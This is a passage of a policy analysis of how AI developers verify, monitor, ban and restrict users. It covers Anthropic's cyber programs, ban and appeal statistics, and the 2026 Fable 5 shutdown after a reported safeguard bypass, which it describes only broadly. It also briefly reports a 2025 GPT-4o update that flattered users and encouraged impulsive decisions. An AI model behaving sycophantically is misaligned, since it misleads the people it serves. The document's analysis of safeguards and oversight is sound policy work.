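Members of these programs give up some privacy in exchange for wider access. Showing a passport to a software company is a modest burden for most professionals, but a serious one for a researcher who works under a pseudonym because criminals or a government might retaliate. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the checks with those that banks must make before they open an account. The comparison also applies to monitoring, which applicants may not like. Checking a customer's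 identity reveals little about what they will do with the money, so banks also watch transactions, and AI developers watch requests for the same reason.

The 30-day storage rule that came with Fable 5 extends this to customers outside the programs. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so the rule affected only organisations with *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which Anthropic discards their data after processing it.

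Anthropic introduced the rule to catch attacks spread over many requests, like the exploit that Trajectory Labs obtained in pieces. The company says the requests may come from different accounts, so it has to store them long enough to compare them. It also says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission and did not introduce the rule for that purpose.

The data retention requirement burdened customers who had done nothing suspicious. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would breach privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That is probably too sweeping, since the GDPR permits storage with a lawful basis and proper safeguards, but lawful storage can still be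 impractical. Anthropic's customers told it that trusting another company with their data meant notifying all their own customers and rewriting contracts. Some also work under rules that limit who may read legal or medical material, which would exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

For such a firm, the retention rule had the same effect as blocking every request. Classifier statistics would not have shown the loss, because the firm never sent any requests.

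Anthropic announced a remedy at the start of September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Under *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, a customer can keep the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the data for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the customer pays its cloud company for storage. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

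Customers gain control over the data, but it is still stored, so they are still monitored. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers must also now staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank can manage that more easily than a regional clinic.

The system's main safety weakness is that a warning sent only to the customer will achieve nothing if a dishonest employee controls the alerts or the whole company is a front. Vetting customers at the start therefore matters more than it did under the old system. Anthropic could reduce the risk by requiring customers to report back on the most serious warnings, or by suspending access automatically when one goes unanswered.

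The new system was still unavailable when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention, and eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have that arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2. These members have weaker safeguards and leave no 30-day record, which is awkward because Anthropic called such records necessary in June. Anthropic presumably knows these members better than most of its customers, so the added risk may be small. If it is, Anthropic could probably have exempted them from the start.

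Smaller customers have gained less. The June rule still applies to subscribers without enterprise plans, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

### Choices in designing a program

A developer first has to decide whether to verify people, organisations or both. Checking only people lets in independent researchers, but the developer can't tell whether they have permission to attack a particular system. If it checks only organisations, it doesn't know who is using the model. For the most dangerous work it makes sense to check both, as Anthropic partly does by limiting Red Team Access to the team named in the application. For ordinary defence, one verified person with a secure login is probably enough.

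How strict the check should be depends on what it unlocks. In a hypothetical program with 10,000 applicants, 50 are malicious. A basic check turns away 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, so it admits five attackers and refuses about 500 legitimate users. A stricter check halves the number of attackers admitted but refuses 20% of honest applicants, or about 2,000. That is about 600 more legitimate users refused for each additional attacker kept out. This may be justified for exploits against a power grid, but it is far too many for malware analysis, especially when an open-weight model can do much of the same work. Tiers let a developer use the strict check for power grid exploits and the basic check for malware analysis.

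Governments, developers or both can decide who gets wider access. Officials may have intelligence about an applicant that no company could obtain, and they do not profit from admitting a large customer. But they may favour domestic firms, and a refused applicant abroad has little hope of changing their minds. Developers know their models better and can process far more applications. Anthropic currently involves the government only in reviewing applicants for the Specialized tier, which seems more reasonable than having it approve every customer of a general-purpose model. It would be better still if Anthropic and the government published how many applicants they refuse and why. Anthropic's lists of required evidence partly address RUSI's complaint about secret criteria, but an applicant refused because of its "environment" learns very little from them.

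Developers still have to decide how quickly to open the program. Starting small made sense for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When a few maintainers repair widely used software, people outside the program benefit too. A small program is much less useful to a hospital that runs its own unusual software, because nobody in the first group has a reason to examine it.

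Delay also does more harm the longer it lasts. Glasswing started in April, and security teams in general could not apply for Mythos until the expansion in October, six months later. That gap is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity. If Anthropic had waited much longer, attackers might have had comparable tools before most defenders did. A designer can guard against this by setting a date for each wider stage at the outset and postponing it only if monitoring detects misuse or testers find a serious gap in the safeguards.

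## Suspending accounts and handling appeals

A developer that sees signs of misuse can suspend the user's account, which stops all their use of the model, including harmless work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). It reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the same period, but nobody outside the company knows how many of the other bans were mistakes.

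### From detection to restoration

Enforcement usually starts with automated detection. Anthropic runs classifiers that each detect one type of violation, and compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar tools, plus blocklists, reports from other users and some human review.

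A match with a known illegal image is strong evidence of a violation, but a guess about a user's age or location is much weaker. 钛媒体's article *Claude封号简史* describes a user who knew that Anthropic does not serve mainland China and had gone unnoticed for over a year. Anthropic then closed the account because its system wrongly classified the user as a child. The regional rule would have justified that ban anyway, but the same error could also lead to a ban for an adult in a country Anthropic serves, such as France.

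The next step is a warning. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules, and it bases warnings to API customers on thresholds for the whole account. If a threshold is a fixed number of violations, a company with a million users of its own will reach it much sooner than a small one with the same proportion of offenders. It would be fairer to use a rate and give the company a chance to remove the offenders first. Developers have good reason to skip the warning in severe cases, since it also alerts an attacker, who can then move to another account.

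A developer can also limit an account without closing it. For example, OpenAI may stop a user from sharing particular content or hide a customised version of ChatGPT that the user has published. If only one subject raises concern, blocking that subject for the account would reduce the risk almost as much as a full suspension, and would harm an innocent user much less.

An honest user who is suspended needs to know the reason in order to answer it. OpenAI's policy is only that it "may" give details and reasons, although European law requires them in some cases. IT之家's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* describes a developer who lost a paid Claude account in October 2026. Anthropic rejected the appeal, citing its usage policy only in general terms, and called a second refusal final. A user in that position has to guess what to explain. Naming the rule and the approximate date of the violation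 would help honest users a lot, and usually wouldn't show an attacker how the detection works.

Anthropic's users appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, while OpenAI's users write to an email address or contact support. Appeals are a poor remedy when the developer already knows that its system failed. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation after a fault had closed accounts. A reply confirmed the fault and asked those still locked out to open a support ticket. OpenAI could probably have found many of these accounts in its records and restored them without waiting for users to ask.

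Even a successful appeal may not restore everything. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* reports that a Russian user got an account back about three hours after appealing, but without its paid subscription. Anthropic refunded $78.97 for the unused period, and the user paid $100 to subscribe again. Banned users can export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

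### When a whole company loses access

On April 18, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American company that handles international transfers and prepaid cards. According to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*, employees lost their conversation histories and the links they had set up between Claude and other tools. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but switching to it would have meant working without those histories and links. Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised more than 15 hours after Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X. April 18 was a Saturday, so the same mistake on a working day would probably have disrupted more work.

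NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes Anthropic's notice to Belo, which named no particular rule. Anthropic said that its automated systems had found many signs of violations and that staff had then reviewed them. Molina called the suspension a false positive, and if it was, the human review failed too. Reviewers who see only the flagged material may be inclined to agree with the system, because they cannot compare that material with ordinary activity.

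Molina credited the public complaint for the result. The complaint may have made no difference, but a company without a large following would reasonably worry that its appeal would take longer.

Outsiders don't know whether one Belo employee set off the suspension or many did. A rule that lets one person's flags suspend a whole organisation greatly increases innocent colleagues' risk of losing access. If each of 60 employees has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive in a year, then suspending everyone instead of only the person flagged raises each employee's chance of losing access from 0.1% to about 5.8%.

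Anthropic distinguishes between a person's account and their organisation's. Someone whose own account is in good standing can see which of their organisations is on hold and ask for a review, but can't use that organisation's account in the meantime. A developer should normally suspend the individual user first, and the whole organisation only if there is evidence against all of it, such as a stolen administrator login or signs that the company is a front.

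### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. By Anthropic's count, the number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, before rising to 1.45 million in the second half, according to Anthropic (2026). The last two columns here follow from the published numbers:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
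|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic gave no reason for the jump in 2026. Growth in Claude's use probably explains some of it, and fake accounts probably explain more. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described resellers that give Chinese AI companies access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once. But accounting for the roughly 10 million additional bans would take about 500 networks of that size. Child abuse material explains very little of the jump, since Anthropic made 15,079 reports about it in those six months,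 equal to about 0.1% of the bans.

Stricter location checks may have contributed. Inc. Russia reports that complaints about bans on Russian accounts began in the spring of 2026 and that Anthropic started asking some users for passports in April. The much larger wave of bans in Russia and Hong Kong came in October, too late to affect these figures.

Appeals rose from about 52,000 to 398,000, or 3.5% of bans, almost the same proportion as before. This suggests that the jump in bans was not only a purge of throwaway accounts. Many of those who appealed may still have broken the rules, for instance by using Claude from an unsupported country. But successful appeals rose about 25-fold, so Anthropic either made many more mistakes that it later recognised or became more willing to reverse its decisions.

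### Estimating the number of wrongful bans

Neither 3.3% nor 0.12% is the rate of wrongful bans for late 2025. The 3.3% figure leaves out everyone who did not appeal. The 0.12% figure rests on the assumption that every ban Anthropic did not reverse was correct. It also falls whenever Anthropic bans more fake accounts, even if the company treats honest users no better.

Fake accounts rarely appeal, because their operators can replace them. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, a new one takes its place. Honest users may give up too, especially if they had a free account and can switch to a rival. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, the number of wrongful bans is the number of reversals divided by two shares: the share of wronged users who appeal, and the share of their appeals that succeed. Nobody has published either, so the shares below are invented:

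| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans, July–December 2025 | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,700 (0.12% of bans) | 42,000 (0.37%) |
| 20% | 50% | 17,000 (1.2%) | 420,000 (3.7%) |
| 5% | 25% | 136,000 (9.4%) | 3.4 million (29%) |

The published figures for 2026 are therefore consistent with very few wrongful bans or with millions. Reversals also don't always correct mistakes. The Russian user who got an account back within three hours said they were using Claude from Russia, which Anthropic does not allow, through a *VPN*, a service that hides a user's location.

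An audit could measure the rate of wrongful bans directly. Outside reviewers would take a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and judge each one from the full record without knowing the outcome of any appeal. If they found 40 mistakes in 2,000 cases, the rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.7%. A 2% rate would mean about 228,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026.

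Fake accounts would probably make up most of a simple random sample, so the auditors should sample paying customers and long-standing accounts separately. They should also contact some users who never appealed, since those users may have an explanation that isn't in the logs. Bans that were justified but given for the wrong reason, like that of the supposed child in China, need their own category. To calculate an honest user's risk of a wrongful ban, the auditors would also need the number of legitimate accounts.

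Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in early 2026, too many for people to have looked closely at most of them. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 650 reviewers working eight hours a day without a day off. Spending 15 minutes on each of the roughly 2,200 daily appeals would have taken about 70 reviewers, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford.

Comparable figures for OpenAI are hard to find. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI does publish European data, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company counts warnings as suspensions of service and may count several actions for one piece of content. Dividing successful appeals by the reported total would therefore make mistakes look rarer than they are.

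Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reported in its European figures that it approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025, far above Anthropic's 3.3%. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because many of Tumblr's cases concern a single post and presumably fewer involve mass-produced accounts.

Social media users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears complaints about accounts suspended in the previous six months on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude. A similar body for AI accounts would need access to sensitive logs, but it would give users like the developer who received the "final" refusal another way to appeal.

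### Researchers who test safeguards

Researchers who test a model's safeguards are especially likely to lose their accounts, because trying 500 jailbreaks for a study triggers the same repeated flags as a criminal's attempts. If they work through a university's shared account, their colleagues may lose access too.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that developers' terms of service and enforcement discourage good-faith safety research. They asked the major developers to commit to a legal safe harbor, which would protect public interest research from legal reprisals, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspensions. The technical one probably matters more from day to day, because a developer can suspend an account much more easily than it can sue.

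The main objection to a safe harbor is that attackers would pose as researchers. TechInformed reports that they already do, and that Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startup schemes because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. But a safe harbor does not require the developer to turn off any safeguards, so classifiers can keep blocking a researcher's requests while the account stays open.

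A developer could register researchers in advance, or restore the account of anyone suspended despite following published rules. Registration lets the developer check researchers' identities and expect unusual traffic, but it may exclude people without an institution, and a researcher may not want to tell a company about a critical study before it starts. Restoring accounts covers more people but leaves them locked out during the review. A developer could offer both and limit the review to a few days.

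Bug bounties provide part of this protection. In August 2024, Anthropic announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, in a program run with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers. The program was initially invitation-only, but the later bounty for Fable 5 was public. A bounty gives testers permission as well as money, but the developer chooses what they may look for. A jailbreak bounty doesn't protect a researcher who wants to measure political bias or publish an unflattering comparison with a rival. Longpre and colleagues' proposal is better suited to that work because it does not depend on whether the developer wants the results.

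### Exclusion by country and ownership

Developers also exclude people because of where they live or who owns their employer, regardless of how they use the model. Anthropic does not serve mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, among other places. In September 2025, it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in countries such as China can force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when they operate abroad.

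CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* cites an executive's estimate that the rule would reduce Anthropic's revenue by an amount in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The expected loss supports the company's claim that security was the motive, although the rule also keeps Claude from competing developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

It is less clear how much risk the rule removed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that within hours Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) was offering Claude users a kit for moving to its own model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes allegations that ByteDance and Ant Financial kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and Microsoft's cloud.

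A Singaporean accounting firm with a Chinese majority owner would probably obey the ownership rule and lose access, while a company determined to copy Claude would look for a way around it. The rule can still be worthwhile if it makes large-scale copying slower and more expensive. But ownership is a crude measure of danger, and exempting low-risk companies that accept monitoring would cut off fewer legitimate users.

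Sudden enforcement adds to that harm. In the October 2026 wave, Inc. Russia reports, some people lost $200-a-month subscriptions after using Claude for more than a year from the same foreign internet address. They were breaking the rules, but if Anthropic had no evidence of dangerous use, it could have given them a few weeks to finish their work and export their data. Enforcement may also affect people who haven't broken any regional rule. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes a user living in New Zealand, which Anthropic serves, who lost access immediately after proving their identity with a Russian passport. The reason is unclear, but if it was the passport, the system wrongly treated nationality as location.

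Developers also earn money from prohibited users until they remove them. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* puts this at about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, and lists unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries among the violations. This revenue gives a developer a financial reason to enforce such rules slowly, and users may take years of inaction as permission.

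### Cutting off competitors

Two of Anthropic's cut-offs in 2025 were mainly for business reasons. In June, it gave Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, less than a week's notice before sharply reducing its direct access to Claude. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Neither reason concerned misuse, and Windsurf's customers had no part in the dispute.

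On August 1, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, which ban using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard in the industry and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to The American Bazaar.

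Anthropic promised to keep OpenAI's access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This mattered because rivals have the skill and motive to find each other's weaknesses, and cutting OpenAI off completely would have made Claude harder to check. The exception also shows that a developer can protect its commercial interests without blocking safety research.

A ban on building competing products can affect many customers besides OpenAI, because AI companies keep entering new markets. Anthropic sells a programming tool, so any customer that builds one with Claude may become a competitor. In early 2026, Anthropic also locked out some developers who paid $100 to $200 a month and used their subscriptions through outside tools, including the open-source agent OpenClaw. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes an X user who complained of losing an account over a small usage-tracking app just after renewing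 for 12 months.

The developer may have sound commercial reasons for such limits, since heavy use through outside tools can cost more than a fixed subscription brings in. But these disputes are rarely as urgent as a cyberattack, so the developer can give notice, disable only the unauthorised connection, and refund anyone who no longer wants the subscription.

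## Withdrawing a whole model and restoring it

When a developer withdraws a model, every user loses access at once, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, switched it off on June 12 and restored it on July 1. Customers had the model for about three days before losing it for about 19. When the shutdown began, nobody had told them what would end it.

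### The order of June 12

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. Jassy then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the hacking skills of other companies' leading models were also a concern. A source quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said that Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. Officials showed the findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had proof.

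The two sides give different accounts of the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company says officials called at 1pm Eastern, gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow. According to Digital Today, Bessent told Amodei that this was the wrong decision.

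The export order arrived at 5:21pm and required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so the company had switched off both models for everyone by about 10pm, less than five hours later. The "ninety minutes" that some customers mentioned in their complaints was the government's deadline for Anthropic.

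The shutdown also affected people who bought Claude through cloud companies. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud service said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

### The negotiations and the return

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. More than 100 executives and security specialists had signed it when it went to the government on Sunday, June 14, and nearly 150 had by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, so Anthropic had no realistic way to meet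 the demand and get the models back.

On June 18, six days into the shutdown, four members of Congress who work on AI policy, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked what criteria the department would use to restore access, how long this would take and who would decide.

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26, a letter from Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use it but did not mention Fable 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Although Mythos 5 was the less restricted model, the government knew who would be using it.

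The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and the three cloud platforms followed soon after.

### What customers lost

Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that users of Notion, software for notes and project management, were without Fable 5 for 18 days, 19 hours and 3 minutes. Custom agents that had run on Fable 5 used Opus 4.8 in the meantime, and the log classes the incident as minor. Because a substitute was ready, these users lost only the difference between the two models.

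That difference could be large for some tasks. In Cyrus' *When is Fable coming back?*, a software company says it used Fable 5 to finish a long-postponed feature in about two days. It also repeats a report from the payments company Stripe that the model completed a change to 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. These are hand-picked successes. Hua's comparison, which covered far more programmers, found no clear fall in their output.

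Security teams lost time they had hoped to use before attackers caught up. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). An American partner that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 had lost two weeks, or about 8% of a six-month lead over open-weight models. Partners abroad waited longer. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners who still had the older Mythos Preview may have lost less.

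Outside the United States, many people were more worried about the precedent. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote of Fable 5 that "British hospitals were piloting it. Not any more", in a post quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026). The pilots had run for three days at most, so they cannot have been essential to patients, but a hospital that had used the model for a year would have received the same few hours' warning. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research non-profit, complained to Willing that users had no right to information or appeal.

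Nobody has published a total for these losses. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure probably counts everyone who had access, including many who never used it.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Officials gave several reasons for the shutdown, and each called for a different remedy. The main reason was the bypass, which a better filter could fix. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that a failure of Fable 5's guardrails would expose Mythos's hacking capabilities. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was dangerous.

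Another official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. A new filter would not address this concern, because the government needed time. Officials were also unhappy about who had Mythos, which could be addressed by shortening the list of organisations with access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Other news reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion.

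In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, not from a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot check whether it justified a shutdown.

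In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It also argued that all models have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled every model with one would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that sets out a fair and transparent process.

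The argument about narrow jailbreaks is strong against a rule that covers all models. It is weaker against the position an official described to Axios, that only models at Mythos's level counted as a threat. If a rule covered only those models, and required a short pause or a temporary block while testers tried variations on a bypass, it would affect very few releases.

### Criticism of both sides

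Security specialists accused the government of making defence harder. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models cannot be used for defensive research. The members of Congress asked whether the department had tested other companies' models to the same standard. The question is fair because Jassy had raised a concern about the whole industry, but the order covered only one company.

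The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Under it, an American criminal could use Fable 5 but a Canadian hospital could not. It also covered Mythos 5, although Anthropic had selected that model's users and already given them fewer safeguards, so they had little to gain from a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Suspending Mythos 5 makes more sense as a response to the dispute over the partner list.

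Anthropic's shutdown was broader still, because it also cut off Americans, whom the order did not mention. The company probably had no choice that evening. But two weeks later it was serving a list of approved US organisations, which suggests that a list prepared in advance could have kept some of them connected. Defence contractors, for example, already record their staff's nationality for other export-controlled work.

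Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that a company cannot call its model uniquely dangerous and then say that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. Both claims can be true, since the first is about the model without safeguards and the second is about one way around those safeguards. But after months of warning about Mythos, Anthropic could hardly expect officials to take its word for the second claim within an afternoon.

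A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. Anthropic could not train a new classifier in 90 minutes, but it might have been able to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it tested the bypass. That would have inconvenienced security teams but kept the model available to everyone else. Published accounts of the calls do not mention such an offer, so it is unknown whether officials would have accepted it.

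### The conditions of return

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic described its side in more detail:

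| Commitment | What it involves | Effect on the risk from bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter classifier | Blocks the technique that Amazon found | Direct, though weaker models could already do the same work |
| Early government testing | Officials get expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before release | May reveal similar bypasses in later models |
| Faster reporting | Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and lets them test the repairs; a team watches for reports day and night | Shortens the time in which a bypass is usable |
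| Sharing intelligence | Officials see reports on misuse before publication | Helps mainly after an attack has begun |
| Joint research | Anthropic provides staff and computing power | Indirect |
| Common standards | Companies and government agree how to judge a jailbreak's severity | Makes an excessive or late response less likely |

The classifier is the only measure known to have changed what an attacker could get from Fable 5 on July 1, and it dealt with the bypass that had prompted the order.

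Early testing is useful, but it would not necessarily have prevented the June dispute. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object to the release. But Anthropic and the government had no agreement on what to do if someone found a bypass afterwards. Faster reporting and a common severity scale come closest to providing one.

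None of the published conditions required Anthropic to check users' nationality. The foreign users whom the order had barred regained access to Fable 5, which supports Transformer's view that the government wanted the model withdrawn for everyone.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The second condition is too broad for customers to use to predict another shutdown.

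### The ChatGPT rollback of April 2025

OpenAI reversed a bad release much faster in 2025. On April 25 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

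Users lost little, because the replacement was the version they had been using a few days earlier. OpenAI also didn't need anyone's permission, and the fault was visible in ordinary conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic had to convince officials about what an attacker might be able to do, which is much harder to show. Customers who went back to Opus 4.8 also lost the newer model's extra ability, which they valued.

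A rollback is a good remedy when an update introduces the danger and the older version is safe. It does not help if both versions have the same weakness, and it can't undo the effects of advice people have already followed. OpenAI also had a chance to avoid the problem before release, when some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests and trials with users looked good.

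### A procedure for developers

As O'Brien and colleagues advised, a developer should decide before an emergency what evidence will trigger each step and who may order it. An invented set of triggers for a model with dangerous hacking skills might look like this:

| Evidence | Immediate step | Who can order it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bypass gives only help that weaker models also give | Leave the model on and improve the classifier | Safety team | One week |
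| A credible source reports a bypass, and nobody knows how far it reaches | Send all requests on that subject to the fallback and test variations | Safety officer on duty | 24 hours |
| Tests show that the bypass exposes the unrestricted model's skills | Keep the subject blocked for everyone except verified users | Head of safety | Three days |
| Attackers are using the bypass and the block does not stop them | Withdraw the model from all but essential customers with secure accounts | Chief executive or a named deputy | Every day |

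Under these rules, Amazon's report would have led to a block on cybersecurity requests for a day or two. Anthropic could have lifted the block once it had compared other models and tested variations on the technique. A developer that screens requests in two stages can impose such a block quickly by skipping the second stage and sending everything the first stage flags to the fallback. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests, the other 95% are handled as before.

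The decision-maker has to be reachable quickly. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that Amodei was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes of the first request, and that the company had offered other senior leaders in the meantime. That is quick for a chief executive, but it would use up most of a 90-minute deadline. Governments and major partners should therefore know in advance which deputies can make the decision.

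The fallback model needs enough spare capacity for a sudden rush of requests. A log from IsDown (2026), which tracks faults in online services, shows errors on Opus 4.8 appearing 73 minutes after the notice that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5. The log gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had had errors earlier that week, so the timing may be a coincidence. Suppose, though, that the older model normally handles 50,000 requests a second and can handle at most 60,000. If a withdrawal sends it another 20,000, one request in seven will fail. The chips that ran the withdrawn model can take over some of the work, but only after engineers have loaded the older model onto them. The developer should rehearse the switch with real traffic.

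The developer should then restrict only the users or uses that pose the danger. It can limit the restriction to one subject, one product, unverified users or one way of reaching the model. An outside order may set the scope, as in June, but a company that already knows which customers can verify their own staff has more to offer in a negotiation.

Customers need a notice that names the affected models, the substitute and the time of the next update. Anthropic immediately said in its statement that its other models would keep working, so customers knew what they could switch to. The company was less helpful about timing. Herrera and Nolan quote an Anthropic executive who said on June 18 that the company was very confident the models would return "in the coming days". Everyone except approved users of Mythos 5 waited 13 more days. A customer who believed the forecast might have put off a worthwhile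 switch, so a developer that does not control the return date should say so.

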